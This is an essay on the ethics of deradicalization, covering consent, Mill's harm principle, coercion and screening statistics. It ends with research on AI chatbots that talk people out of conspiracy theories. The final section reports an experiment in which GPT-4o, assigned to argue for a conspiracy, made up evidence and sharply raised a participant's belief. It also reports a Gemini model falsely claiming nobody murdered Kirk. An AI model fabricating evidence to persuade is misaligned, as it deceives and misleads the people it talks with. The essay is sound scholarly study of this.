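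In April 2021, a polling company asked 1,800 UK residents to imagine that a neighbor had just come home on probation after serving a prison sentence for incitement to terrorism. Half also read that, according to prison experts, he had successfully completed a rehabilitation program. In *Combating the Terrorist Stigma*, Clubb, Altier and colleagues (2024) compared how likely each group said they were to do four things, on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

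| Action | Average without the program | Average with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Invite him to local social activities | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Advise him on finding a job or course | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Try to avoid him | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Warn others about him | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Only the differences in how likely people were to invite or avoid him were clearly larger than chance would produce. Even people who knew about the program were, on average, slightly unlikely to invite him. People might be less welcoming to a real neighbor than to an imaginary one. Clubb and colleagues cite research finding that former fighters in northern Uganda received 15 percent fewer resources even in communities that said they accepted them.

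In *Criminal or Terrorist?*, a survey experiment with 1,021 American adults, Mary Beth Altier (2023) found less support for rehabilitating terrorists after release than for rehabilitating other criminals. Support was also lower for an Islamist than for a white nationalist, though it rose if the Islamist was a juvenile with a less serious conviction. Respondents most often said that evidence of effectiveness would make them more supportive, but very little such evidence exists.

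In *No Peace Without Punishment?*, Revkin and Kao (2022) asked Iraqis about civilians who had cooked or cleaned for ISIS or married its fighters. According to Clubb and colleagues, respondents were more willing to take such people back after six months of community service, but not after a long prison sentence. Completing a rehabilitation program also helped, as did a request from a tribal or religious leader. Welsh and Khadka argue in *The Reintegration of Women and Children Defecting from Armed Groups during Conflict* that acceptance in Somalia depends on the defector's gender and age.

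All these surveys are about letting someone back into the community, not changing what he believes. An earlier British experiment came closer to measuring views on changing beliefs. In *Revisiting the De-Radicalisation or Disengagement Debate*, Clubb, Barnes and colleagues (2019) showed people an invented news story about a government program for returning ISIS fighters. One version described a "disengagement and desistance" program that offered practical help, and another described a "de-radicalisation" program that aimed to change radical ideology.

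*The De-Radicalisation or Disengagement Debate*, a poster by Clubb and Barnes, reports average support scores of 3.77 for deradicalization and 3.51 for disengagement. Yet people expected deradicalization to do less to make the country safer (3.16 against 3.45) and to reduce reoffending (3.02 against 3.35). The difference in support is the least reliable of these results. The poster gives p = 0.03, which fits a test for a difference in one direction only, but the researchers had not predicted a direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.055.

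It is odd to prefer a program one expects to work less well. Clubb and colleagues suggest that some people see deradicalization as a kind of punishment. If so, its popularity is poor evidence that people think it respects participants. Support can also disappear quickly. Counter Terror Business' *Selling de-radicalisation to the public* mentions the backlash when a former participant reoffends.

### The argument from consent

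A client who asks for help, can stop at any time and is later glad that he changed has little to complain about. Outsiders have little right to complain on his behalf, because the staff are helping him carry out his own decision. Stefan's contact with Exit Sweden was close to this ideal.

A participant's consent has to cover what the staff do. A man who asks for protection from his old comrades has not asked anyone to change his religion or politics. EXIT-Deutschland addresses this by openly requiring the people it helps to examine their ideology critically.

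Being glad of the change afterwards is the weakest of the three conditions. A young man whom ISIS has just recruited is also glad that he changed, and successful indoctrination would always leave people glad. A person's approval helps justify the change only if the process left them able to reject its conclusions. Regret is more informative, because a program that shaped people's minds improperly would be unlikely to teach them to regret it.

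The French center at Pontourny shows that people can be less free to refuse or leave a program than its rules imply. Its residents were officially volunteers. *La prière et le drapeau* (Beunas, 2020) reviews a book by three researchers who interviewed and observed the staff. The researchers call the voluntary principle largely a fiction, because local officials pressured people into going. Many residents soon wanted to leave, and the center found various ways to hold them back.

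Consent is also rare among the people who worry governments most. David Vallat, a French convert who befriended Islamist militants in Bosnia in the 1990s, laughed when a reporter asked about voluntary programs. "Nobody knows they are radicalized," he said in The Atlantic's *What Went Wrong With France's Deradicalization Program?* (2017).

### Why adults' consent to conversion therapy is not enough

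Suppose a 30-year-old gay man books conversion therapy. Nobody threatens him, he can stop going, and afterwards he says he is happier. He meets all three conditions. Canada bans the practice even for consenting adults. Germany bans it for adults only if their consent was defective, for instance because someone deceived or threatened them.

Neo-Nazis hurt other people, which is a good reason for taxpayers to fund exit programs. Being gay hurts no one, but that doesn't explain what is wrong with conversion therapy. Adults often pay strangers to help them change harmless things about themselves, such as shyness or a fear of flying, and few people want to ban that.

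Harm to the client better explains the objection to conversion therapy. Medical and psychological associations oppose it because they see no good evidence that it changes anyone's orientation, and because people who have been through it report more depression and suicidal thoughts. Someone who agrees to it believing that it is safe and effective has not given informed consent. The evidence that exit programs work is not much better, but there is no comparable record of harm from exit counseling, although few researchers have looked for one. If such a record emerged, participants' written consent would not excuse the program.

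Many people would object to conversion therapy even if it were safe and worked, probably because of the pressure behind the request. A man may want to change because his parents would otherwise disown him, and in that case the parents ought to change. But extremists also act under pressure. Felix Benneckenstein, for example, called EXIT-Deutschland after a spell in jail.

One test is whether the person would still want to change if nobody disapproved of him. Stefan probably would have, because he had already stopped believing in the movement's ideas. Many gay men who seek conversion therapy probably would not. But some would, for religious reasons, and some neo-Nazis leave only because their girlfriends or employers have had enough. For them it matters whether the disapproval is fair. It is fair to shun a man for beating up immigrants but not for loving another man, though saying so relies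 on a judgment about values as well as on consent.

The last difference is that extremism rests partly on beliefs that can be false. A neo-Nazi may think that some races are inferior and that Jews secretly run governments, and evidence can count against both claims. Attraction to men is not a belief, so a therapist who wants to remove it has to use something other than evidence. But the client's conviction that he is sick or damned could be false, and a counselor could reasonably discuss that with him.

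Extremism also includes values that evidence alone cannot refute, such as putting one's own people above all others. Still, people usually have reasons for their values and can reconsider them. The risk to clients is the best ground for banning conversion therapy, but the role of beliefs in extremism better explains how someone can try to change a neo-Nazi's mind and still respect him.

### A right to form attitudes in light of reasons

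Ratoff's *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) starts from a right that other philosophers and legal scholars recognize, the right against significant interference with one's mind without consent. Ratoff argues that this is a right to form attitudes in light of reasons. On his view, arguing with someone is permissible but secretly drugging him is not, because only the argument gives him reasons to assess. He thinks the right also protects people against subliminal messages and against advertising or nudges that give no reasons.

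Thomas Douglas defends a similar right in his book *Protecting Minds*. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the right protects people against actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. One of his examples is the loot box, a randomized reward in a computer game.

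A person can waive the right against interference by consenting to the interference. For example, an alcoholic may choose to take a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, even though taking it involves no argument against alcohol. Consent can therefore justify methods that bypass a person's reasoning, and good reasons can justify trying to persuade him even if he never asked. A program that bypasses his reasoning without his consent cannot be justified on either ground.

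The right gives no ground for stopping an adult who has freely chosen conversion therapy, so an objection to the therapy has to rest on harm and pressure. A missionary who stops a gay stranger and argues that the stranger's life is sinful does not violate the right either, however cruel the conversation is.

In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall doubts that giving reasons is as respectful as it looks. He assumes that people hold their political beliefs largely for personal reasons unrelated to evidence, and that these beliefs are tied to their self-esteem as thinkers. A persuader can then ignore the personal reasons, which is insensitive; bring them up, which is uncivil; or work on them without saying so, which is manipulative.

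This describes a mentor's position rather well. He can debate race with a young man who joined the movement for companionship, tell him directly that he was just lonely, or quietly find him new friends. But Marshall claims only that persuasion is disrespectful unless something outweighs or removes the problem, and a request does much to remove it. A client who asks why he fell for the movement has invited a conversation about his loneliness, unlike a pupil whose teacher reported him.

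### A mentor, a job, a friend and an advert

A mentor's argument is the easiest case to justify. Rashad Ali's Socratic questioning of Channel clients is the sort of influence that Ratoff permits. But the mentor has to be honest, because invented experiences, like those in the Zurich experiment on Reddit, give a person false information to reason with.

A job offer gives a man good reason to turn up sober and stay out of fights, but no evidence about race or religion. If he gets to know his Turkish colleagues and finds they are nothing like what he had heard, that experience is evidence, and he can draw his own conclusions from it. If the employer will hire him only after he renounces his views, the wage gives him a reason to say he has renounced them but doesn't bear on whether they are true. Programs can therefore justify offering practical help in return for changed conduct much more easily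 than in return for changed beliefs.

A former extremist who befriends a client can give him good reasons to change his views. The friend can testify from experience that the movement's talk of brotherhood ended when he needed help. Over months, the client also learns whether his friend keeps his promises, which is a sensible basis for trusting him on other matters. But the client may also adopt his friend's opinions simply to avoid losing him. Seeing whether the friendship survives an open disagreement would help distinguish these cases. A former extremist who withdraws whenever the client defends his old views is using the client's dependence on him to change those views.

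An advert aimed at loneliness can be honest or manipulative depending on what it leads to. One that reads "Feeling overwhelmed?" and leads to a free conversation offers a lonely person something he has reason to want, and does not by itself affect his politics. One that showed laughing friends next to a political slogan would use his longing for company to draw him to the slogan, though that longing is no evidence for it. On Ratoff's view, this is objectionable even if the slogan is true. It would rarely count as serious interference, because a few seconds of advertising seldom alter anyone's mind significantly, but showing the advert to someone fifty times, timed to his worst evenings, would be harder to excuse.

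### What an extremist gives up

Even good arguments may fail. Cardiff University's 2023 essay *Extremism and the Good Life* quotes Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a homophobic American congregation. When she began to think about leaving, the prospect of losing everyone she loved was so terrible that her "faculties simply shut down". People who leave such groups can also lose their standing, their sense of identity and the comfort of knowing exactly who is good and who is bad.

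The essay calls these losses ethical costs, a term from the philosopher Jennifer Morton, because what is lost is part of a good life even when the group is vile. It concludes that extremists need to glimpse a different good life before they can take the arguments against their views seriously. Cardiff University's first part also warns against assuming that extremists only want friends and status, since many are convinced that the ideology is true.

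Giving a client a job and friends is easier to defend if it helps him respond to reasons. Fear can keep him from asking whether he was wrong, and he has less to fear if he has somewhere else to go. However, a cult that offers a lonely student a home could make the same defense. The defense holds only if the person stays free to reach the other conclusion. A client isn't free in this way if the program will take away his apartment for keeping his faith, because fear of losing his home would then influence his decision.

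The costs also matter for consent, so a program should tell a client early on that he may lose his friends and perhaps his family, just as a doctor tells a patient about side effects. Some clients would decide not to go on, and the program would have to accept that.

### Objections about belief and power

Gérald Bronner, a sociologist who worked at Pontourny, rejected the word "deradicalization" because it implies removing beliefs from a person's mind. "Everyone has the right to believe what he wants," he told The Atlantic. He wanted to teach residents to notice deceptive reasoning, such as the reasoning behind conspiracy theories. Horgan has gone further and doubted whether programs can reverse radicalization in the way they suggest.

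Bronner's aim of teaching residents to reason better fits Ratoff's view well, since someone who reasons better can still decide for himself, but the center did not keep to that aim. Bronner and his colleagues had a test designed to measure how far the residents' worldviews were changing. The researchers whose book Beunas reviews think the center's designers at first treated religious practice like an addiction that residents could be weaned off. Staff ended up chasing people who were praying, which was disrespectful even though teaching them to spot bad arguments was respectful. The center eventually hired a chaplain.

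Horgan's doubt is compatible with the stories of people like Stefan, who did change their minds. A mentor can give someone reasons to drop a belief, though he cannot remove it himself. People who run programs and promise more than this should have to prove they can deliver it.

Pettinger (2017), in *De-radicalization and Counter-radicalization*, raises the more political objection that preventive programs silence legitimate grievances, let governments promote their preferred version of a religion, and mark out minorities as suspect. The British government, he writes, stopped favoring the Muslim Council of Britain largely because the council opposed the Iraq war, and turned to less critical groups. An officer at an Australian prison said that the prison had let two imams go "because they were not doing and saying the right things". The Saudi program has reportedly taught prisoners that attacks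 inside the kingdom are wrong without discouraging jihad in occupied countries, a position that mainly serves the government's interests.

Pettinger adds that such a program might once have targeted the suffragettes. Some suffragettes set fire to buildings, and a program could have tried to stop the arson without challenging their demand for the vote. So his example is a strong argument against treating radical opinions as the problem, but a weak one against helping people give up violence.

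His charge of discrimination needs updating. He cites a report that 70 percent of people referred to Channel were Muslims, but officials recorded an Islamist concern in only 8 percent of the latest year's Prevent referrals. Although the two figures measure different things, the program's focus has clearly broadened. Altier's survey suggests that the public would support some of the unequal treatment he fears.

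Pettinger quotes the German specialist Daniel Koehler as wanting "ideological reassessment as the basis of practical work", but Clubb and colleagues also list him among the writers who discuss a moral legitimacy problem. If a state program changes the politics or religion of people who have broken no law, critics can say officials are deciding which opinions are acceptable.

Some state programs avoid this by working only with people who have committed crimes, but then help comes late. Danish prison programs forbid staff to ask certain questions about a prisoner's politics. A less restrictive rule would let officials argue openly, as ministers do, but forbid them to make a person's freedom or benefits depend on whether he agrees. That rule would not have saved Pontourny, where the trouble began with pressure to attend.

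Stefan went to Exit Sweden, an independent organization, of his own accord, so Pettinger's and Koehler's criticism gives him little reason to object to what it did. Their criticism applies mainly to programs that begin with an official's concern, and it should make staff in those programs cautious about which beliefs they try to change. Pettinger describes research on former combatants in Northern Ireland, many of whom had become more radical in prison. They had also renounced violence and were working to keep others out of it. If someone had talked them out of their politics, they might have lost interest in that work.

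## Harm prevention as the limit on unrequested programs

Jama, the student in Aarhus who told his classmates they deserved stoning, never asked anyone to change his mind, so the city needed another justification for mentoring him. The usual one is that such programs protect other people. This also limits whom the programs can target without a request, because many people whose opinions alarm a teacher are no danger to anyone.

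John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known statement of this limit. Its harm principle allows society to use power over an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others", not for his own physical or moral good. This power includes the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties.

Mill's principle limits power used over someone "against his will", so it matters most when nobody asked for the program. Mill left people free to do things that affect others, provided those others give their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Exit Sweden used no power over Stefan, who could stop coming whenever he liked. Officials who act on a referral have no such consent, so if they use any power over the person, they have to show that he might harm someone.

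Mill thought society could interfere with someone only when there was definite damage, or "a definite risk of damage," to a person or the public. For example, he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but not a man simply for being drunk. He also thought society should not interfere when doing so would cause more harm than it prevented.

One of Mill's reasons was that the public judges fairly well what injures it, but is as likely to be wrong as right about what is good for somebody else. He also argued from fairness, warning against "the logic of persecutors", who think that they are right and so may persecute others, but that others are wrong and so may not persecute them.

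Mill made two exceptions to the harm principle. The first is children, whom adults may protect from their own mistakes. Most people referred to Prevent are under 18, so the principle does not settle their cases, and officials have to ask whether a mentor, or a police record, is good for the child. The second, notorious exception shows how easily even a great defender of liberty could decide that some people were not ready for it. Mill accepted despotism over peoples he called barbarians, provided that it improved them.

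### Conduct before belief

In *Navigating Radicalization Concepts*, the Australian criminologist Keiran Hardy (2020) used the harm principle to take sides in three disputes. Some researchers consider a person radicalized once he holds extremist beliefs, and others only once he acts on them. Hardy prefers the second definition. He also favors focusing on violent rather than non-violent extremism, and on disengagement rather than deradicalization. In his view, governments can justify intervening when there is a direct risk of harm, but not just because someone's beliefs differ from the mainstream.

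Such a policy would have given priority to Axel Rudakubana, who had a knife and no clear ideology, without extending Prevent to non-violent ideas. Ali Harbi Ali, who later killed an MP, is a harder case. His school had seen no sign of violence, so Hardy's approach would have given officials little reason to act. But discussing his beliefs with him did not prevent the murder either.

In *Democracy and deradicalisation programmes*, Anke van Gorp (2013) finds no legal ground for intervening when people develop radical ideas without committing crimes. This line is stricter than Hardy's, but Hardy's is better when someone has packed a bag to join ISIS in a country where this is not a crime, because the risk is direct.

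The evidence supports Hardy's view that belief and violence are only weakly linked. His article on radicalization for Griffith University cites polling that found that up to 100 million people worldwide sympathize with the aspirations of terrorist groups. The vast majority will never commit an act of violence. Many young recruits to ISIS, however, had only a rudimentary understanding of its ideology. Looking for radical beliefs would therefore find millions of harmless people and miss some dangerous ones.

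An official could object to settling for disengagement by saying that he wants to change someone's beliefs to prevent harm, the one purpose for which Mill allowed coercion. But Mill also insisted on "absolute freedom of opinion and sentiment", and most of the former militants whom John Horgan interviewed had left militancy without being deradicalized. If people can stop using violence without changing their beliefs, the state can protect the public by demanding only that they stop.

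### Why Mill would allow most persuasion

The harm principle allows people to try to talk someone out of his beliefs. Mill thought that a man's own good was a good reason for "reasoning with him, or persuading him, or entreating him", and that others could even force their advice on him as long as he made the final decision. Someone who spends a train journey arguing with a neo-Nazi may annoy him, but does not violate the principle. Hardy's third preference is therefore too strict for a program that only persuades.

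Much depends on whether a program only persuades people or also uses power over them. Mill counted making someone suffer for refusing as compulsion. Moonshot's adverts are not compulsion, because nothing happens to people who ignore them. A Channel mentor's argument isn't either, if the client can safely refuse to meet him. But the police check and the record come before anyone asks for consent, and they are uses of power however gentle the mentor is.

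The harm principle also has little to do with Help for Syria, since nobody had to read its leaflets. Mill thought "falsehood or duplicity" toward other people deserved moral condemnation, which is a separate objection to that sort of campaign.

A government that tries to persuade people differs from a private individual who does so, because it also runs the police. In *Toward an Ethical Framework for Countering Extremist Propaganda Online*, Henschke and Reed (2021) propose judging online efforts by five criteria: free speech, the decision maker's moral authority, transparency, privacy and effectiveness. They would allow the removal of an extremist post only if it also shows significant disrespect for individuals, is likely to cause significant harm or belongs to a persistent pattern. They admit that "significant" is vague, and the disrespect criterion goes beyond Mill, who did not treat offense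 as harm.

Henschke and Reed add two safeguards for programs that try to change minds. The agency involved should be independent of the police, the military and the intelligence services, and it should make its role public as early as possible. If an effort can succeed only through deception, they want its designers to start again. RICU's secret campaigns were unacceptable by this standard. Channel has a problem too, since the police attend every panel.

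The framework is harder to apply to one practice that Henschke and Reed describe but don't condemn. Former extremists and religious scholars join online forums under pseudonyms, get to know the members and gradually draw them into debates about their views. A pseudonym may protect these counselors, but that doesn't justify letting members confide in them for months without knowing that they work for a program, especially if the counselors might have to report what they hear.

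### Howard's duty to answer dangerous speech

Mill thought people may argue with extremists, but the political theorist Jeffrey Howard, in *Terror, Hate and the Demands of Counter-Speech*, thinks they often have a duty to. In his example, Samantha is trying to persuade Lenny that he ought to kill an innocent woman, Victoria. Bart, a bystander, can protect Victoria only by showing Lenny that his beliefs are false, and he can do so without much burden to himself. On Howard's view, Bart has a duty to try, for the same reason that he would have a duty to pull Victoria out of a river if she were drowning.

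Lenny may not have decided anything yet, so one could object that there is no attack to prevent. Howard replies that the reasons for rescuing drowning swimmers are also reasons for putting up signs about dangerous currents. He adds that people are probably easier to dissuade before they commit to a plot. This is a good argument for early action, but unlike a warning sign, which places no burden on swimmers, early police action can place a heavy burden on a harmless person.

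Howard avoids this problem because the duty he proposes requires only talk. Physically defending Victoria would mean hurting Lenny, and Bart would have to judge how much force was proportionate. In Howard's view, persuading Lenny does not harm him, even if he finds it stressful. Howard is a little too quick here, because Lenny could lose his friends and family by giving up his beliefs, which is a setback even when he is right to give them up. Bart still has a duty to persuade him when a life is at stake, but he also has some responsibility for what happens to Lenny afterwards.

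The duty to speak up applies only to speech that openly or implicitly encourages criminal violence. It leaves people some discretion over when to speak and demands less of those the speech threatens. Because the duty is to speak effectively, speaking up is optional if it will change nothing and wrong if it is likely to make matters worse. A campaign's organizers would therefore be doing wrong if they kept running a message after finding that it increases extremism, whatever their intentions.

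Following the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, Howard doubts that logical arguments change many moral views. He suggests using unexpected messengers, such as a conservative Muslim who harshly criticizes the West but opposes terrorism, or introducing someone to a new person or a film. These methods can give people real evidence. But effectiveness alone is a dangerous standard, because Breakthrough Media also hid the government's role to be effective. Howard's duty therefore also needs a rule against deception.

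McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, thinks people can argue with someone they have already decided is wrong without problematic deception, and disagrees with Fantl's view that they should rarely do so. To avoid seeming dishonest, a mentor who invites his client to debate Nazism can admit that he does not expect to change his own mind.

### Buchanan's comparison with mental illness

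The philosopher Allen Buchanan (2026), in *The Ethics of Combatting Pernicious Ideological Beliefs*, goes much further than Howard and defends coercion. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Some ideological beliefs harm the people who hold them, and also harm others by motivating what the believers do.
2. Ideologies usually include ways of managing belief that protect it from correction. A conspiracy theory, for example, can treat every denial as part of the conspiracy.
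3. Evidence and argument may therefore fail, and correcting the belief may require coercion without consent.
4. Some effects of ideology closely resemble serious mental illness. In particular, ideology can disable "theory of mind", the ability to infer reliably from people's behavior what they believe and intend.
5. When an impairment has made someone incompetent, others may intervene to restore his competence.

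Buchanan calls the last step "remedial soft paternalism", where soft paternalism means interfering for a person's own good when his ability to choose is impaired. He concludes that coercive correction can be justified in principle, even solely for the believer's benefit. This does not flatly contradict Mill, who applied his principle only to people "in the maturity of their faculties". The disagreement is about whether an ideology can exclude an adult from that group.

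A group can probably sometimes damage a member's sense of self and competence to act. Metz argues in *Unlearning Agency* that cults can do this, and gives the example of several men in the Heaven's Gate cult who volunteered for castration. But in Metz's account the damage comes from manipulation. A man who has absorbed racist ideas from his uncle has not been through anything similar, even if his beliefs are just as false.

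A neo-Nazi's failure to understand people is also usually selective. He may see a plot in everything a Jewish neighbor does and still know exactly when his boss is annoyed. That looks more like prejudice than a lost ability. Milder versions are common in ordinary politics, where people readily assume the worst about their opponents' motives. If misreading opponents made someone incompetent, governments could coerce a large part of the electorate. Officials make such mistakes too, as the police did with Jama.

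The second step is also difficult because, if an ideology protects itself from correction, an official may treat a man's rejection of the official's arguments as a symptom. IJFAB's *Involuntary Treatment of the Mentally Ill*, an article on a bioethics site, objects to the same reasoning in psychiatry, where a patient who denies being ill seems to prove that he is. A fair assessment would need evidence that does not depend on whether the man agrees with the assessor. Psychologists could show him recordings of strangers from the group he hates, ask him to predict what they will do next and compare his predictions with what they did. If he did about as well as other people, he would not have the impairment.

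Buchanan's other work raises the question of who should do the assessing. In *The Explanatory Power of Ideology*, Buchanan notes that theories of ideology need not single out one group as irrational, since they may attribute sexist beliefs to women as well as men, and capitalist beliefs to workers as well as capitalists. Government psychologists could also be influenced by ideology. In *Theories of Ideology*, Buchanan and Levinson explain that some definitions count only beliefs that support an oppressive order as ideologies, while others can also include beliefs that challenge it. A government that used the broader definition could treat its radical critics as patients.

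Comparing such beliefs to delusions is also in some tension with Buchanan (2025), who holds in *Responsibility for Ideological Beliefs* that people can be morally to blame for them, since doctors do not usually blame patients for their delusions. Buchanan could answer that a drunk driver is both impaired and to blame, because he chose to drink. That answer works for someone who sought out propaganda as an adult, but much less well for someone raised in a racist family.

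Even if the comparison holds, a treatment meant to restore competence should end when the patient is competent, whatever he then believes. If a man learned to judge his neighbors' intentions accurately but remained a white nationalist, his treatment would have succeeded, and the state would have to let him go. Soft paternalism therefore cannot justify the Saudi center's demand that inmates give up their beliefs.

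Coercion also requires a treatment that works, and no compulsory program has yet passed a sound test. Buchanan may well be right that coercion could be justified in principle for someone in the grip of a cult, but his argument doesn't justify any existing deradicalization program without much better evidence that the program works.

### The absolute protection of inner belief

A state that tried Buchanan's approach might also break international law. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought. In *Freedom of thought* (2021), Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, discusses four proposed elements of this right: people need not disclose their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may impermissibly alter their thoughts, and states should provide an environment in which people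 can think freely.

*Freedom of Thought*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that Shaheed considers freedom of thought an absolute right. A government may restrict a speech to prevent violence, but it may not violate an absolute right even for that purpose. This standard is stricter than weighing harms against benefits. If the Saudi center's exam on religious beliefs violates freedom of thought, a low relapse rate would not excuse it.

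The difficulty is the word "impermissibly", since good arguments also alter people's thoughts and nobody thinks human rights law forbids them. İnanç Özgürlüğü Girişimi's *UN Special Rapporteur freedom of thought increasingly violated worldwide* quotes a statement in Shaheed's report that it does not conclusively settle what "thought" or "freedom of thought" means. The clearest violations are programs that make people reveal their beliefs and detain them until they give acceptable answers. An order to meet a social worker about housing is much easier to defend, provided the person doesn't have to reveal his opinions.

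### Ten dangerous people in a million

Even officials who care only about preventing violence have to find the people who will commit it. Suppose 10 people in a population of 1,000,000 will turn violent, and a test flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. The test would flag 9 of the 10, along with about 10,000 people who will not turn violent.

A person whom the test flags therefore has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being dangerous. His chance was 1 in 100,000 before the test, so the result is very informative, but he is still almost certainly harmless. What officials may do about him depends on how much it would burden everyone the test flags.

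| Response to everyone flagged | Total cost to the 10,000 harmless people |
|---|---|
| An advert that takes ten seconds to ignore | about 28 hours |
| An hour's conversation that anyone can decline | at most 10,000 hours |
| A police record kept for six years | 60,000 years on file |
| A compulsory ten-month residential course | about 8,300 years away from home |

The advert is easy to justify even if it rarely works. The conversation is too, if the staff offer general support and do not tell 10,000 people that they look like future terrorists. The police record is much harder to defend because it means keeping files on more than 1,000 harmless people for each dangerous one, although it helps investigators if one of the nine later attacks someone. Deleting most of the files after a few months would reduce the harm considerably.

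The compulsory course would be wrong even if it worked perfectly. If each of the nine would otherwise kill one person with 40 years left to live, the course would save 360 years of life, but harmless people would spend 8,300 years on it. A year on the course is far less bad than losing a year of life, but it would have to be less than about one twenty-third as bad for the course to do more good than harm. Mill's principle gives a simpler reason to reject it, because he required a definite risk before society used power over a person, and a risk of 1 in 1,100 is not definite.

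A second, equally accurate test that made its mistakes independently would flag 8 of the 9 dangerous people and about 100 of the others, raising the chance that a person flagged by both tests is dangerous to roughly 1 in 13. In practice, mistakes are seldom independent. A devout teenager who alarms his teacher may alarm a police officer for the same reason. Evidence about conduct helps more, because a boy who says he took a knife to school to stab someone belongs to a much smaller and more dangerous group than a boy with intolerant opinions does. There is therefore a statistical as well as a moral case for acting on conduct before belief.

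People wrongly flagged by a test also need a way to correct the mistake. Henschke and Reed mention a man whom Twitter suspended after he threatened to kill a mosquito. They want anyone in his position to be able to learn which message caused the decision and contest it.

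## Conversations with AI that change political beliefs

Everyone who clicked on the same Moonshot advert got the same playlist, whatever had drawn them to ISIS. A chatbot can first ask each person what drew them. If a young man answers that he wants to defend Syrian civilians, the chatbot can describe how ISIS treated civilians, and if he objects that this is Western propaganda, it can respond to that objection. Rashad Ali's talks with Channel clients also start from the client's own reasons, but he can see only a few people at a time, while a chatbot can talk to thousands.

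Most of the research so far is about conspiracy theories. These overlap with extremism, since many neo-Nazis believe that Jews secretly run governments, but plenty of people who believe conspiracy theories have nothing to do with extremist groups.

### How the method works

The method comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). Many psychologists had thought that facts could hardly change conspiracy beliefs, because these beliefs satisfy a need for certainty or control. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier rebuttals had been too general. Two people who believe the same conspiracy theory may rely on different evidence, and a committed believer often knows more details than the person arguing with them.

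Each participant described a conspiracy theory he believed and his evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated his confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then gave the model his reasons and rating and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" him that the theory was wrong. The participant and the model exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic. The researchers told everyone they were talking to an AI.

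Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Participants in both experiments lost about a fifth of their initial confidence. In the first, 27 percent ended below the midpoint of the scale, so nearly three quarters still leaned toward their theory. The researchers asked these participants again after 10 days and two months and found no significant rebound.

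The effect was smaller among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world. Their belief fell by 5.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect could be close to zero. The effect was also smaller among people who distrusted AI or public institutions. A deradicalization program would probably encounter many people like this.

In June 2026 the journal *Science* issued a warning about the study's data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added faulty rows to the public dataset. The researchers corrected the dataset, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the average fall in belief is still about 20 percent.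 More reassuringly, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

### Rumors about two shootings

In *Just the facts*, a 2025 follow-up, the same team tried eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. Most of the variations made little difference, and the researchers concluded that the conversations worked mainly because of the facts and evidence in them. If so, the method should work less well in the first days after an event, when rumors spread quickly and few facts are known.

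*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each run after an attack. In July 2024 a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and in September 2025 another killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Within 11 days of each attack, the researchers recruited American adults online and analyzed the responses of those who suspected a conspiracy, 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second. They randomly assigned half to a conversation with a Google Gemini model instructed to talk them out of their theory, a quarter to read a list of 15 checked facts, and a quarter to debate with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

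Both attacks happened after Google had trained the models, so the researchers had to supply the facts in the instructions. They separated what investigators had confirmed from rumors that investigators had debunked, and marked open questions, such as the Trump gunman's motive. The first set of instructions also prohibited coercion and ended with a line of pseudo-code containing terms like "MEGAPERSUASION" and "EpistemicToothbrush". Nobody tested whether these terms had any effect, and the researchers dropped them for the second experiment. Even with the facts supplied, the model's replies in 34 conversations included the false claim that nobody had murdered Kirk, which could easily strengthen someone's suspicion of a cover-up.

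Talking with the model about their own theory lowered participants' belief in it by 7.0 points compared with the pets group after the Trump shooting, and by 7.5 points after Kirk's death, roughly half the effect in the 2024 study. Reading the list of facts lowered belief by only about 1 point compared with the pets group, so a conversation apparently adds a great deal, although some people may just have skimmed the list. Because little was known about the Trump gunman, the model relied less on evidence in those conversations than in ones about older conspiracy theories, and more often asked questions or advised people to wait for reliable information.

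The researchers later asked participants about new events to see whether the effect carried over. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, the police caught another gunman on his property. Among the 270 believers who answered a survey about it, those who had talked to the model about the first attempt had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden. The Kirk experiment had a larger follow-up, with 872 people and an analysis registered in advance. It found no difference in conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan. General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had come back. The larger and more careful follow-up therefore gives little reason to expect lasting protection against new rumors.

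Participants in the Kirk experiment were also asked whether political violence is ever justified. Average support was 12.1 out of 100 after the debunking conversation and 12.0 after the one about pets. Support was already so low that the debunking conversation could hardly reduce it. The scores also show that people can suspect a plot behind a political murder and still reject violence, so weakening belief in conspiracies does not necessarily reduce the danger.

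### When the model argues for the conspiracy

One American was 49 percent confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from planes to control people's behavior. After a conversation in which GPT-4o made up evidence for this, their confidence was 99 percent. It fell to 10 percent after the researchers revealed the deception and had the model rebut the false claims.

This person was one of 3,996 American adults who took part in four experiments for *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026). Everyone chose a theory they were unsure about, and about nine in ten of the theories were false. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory.

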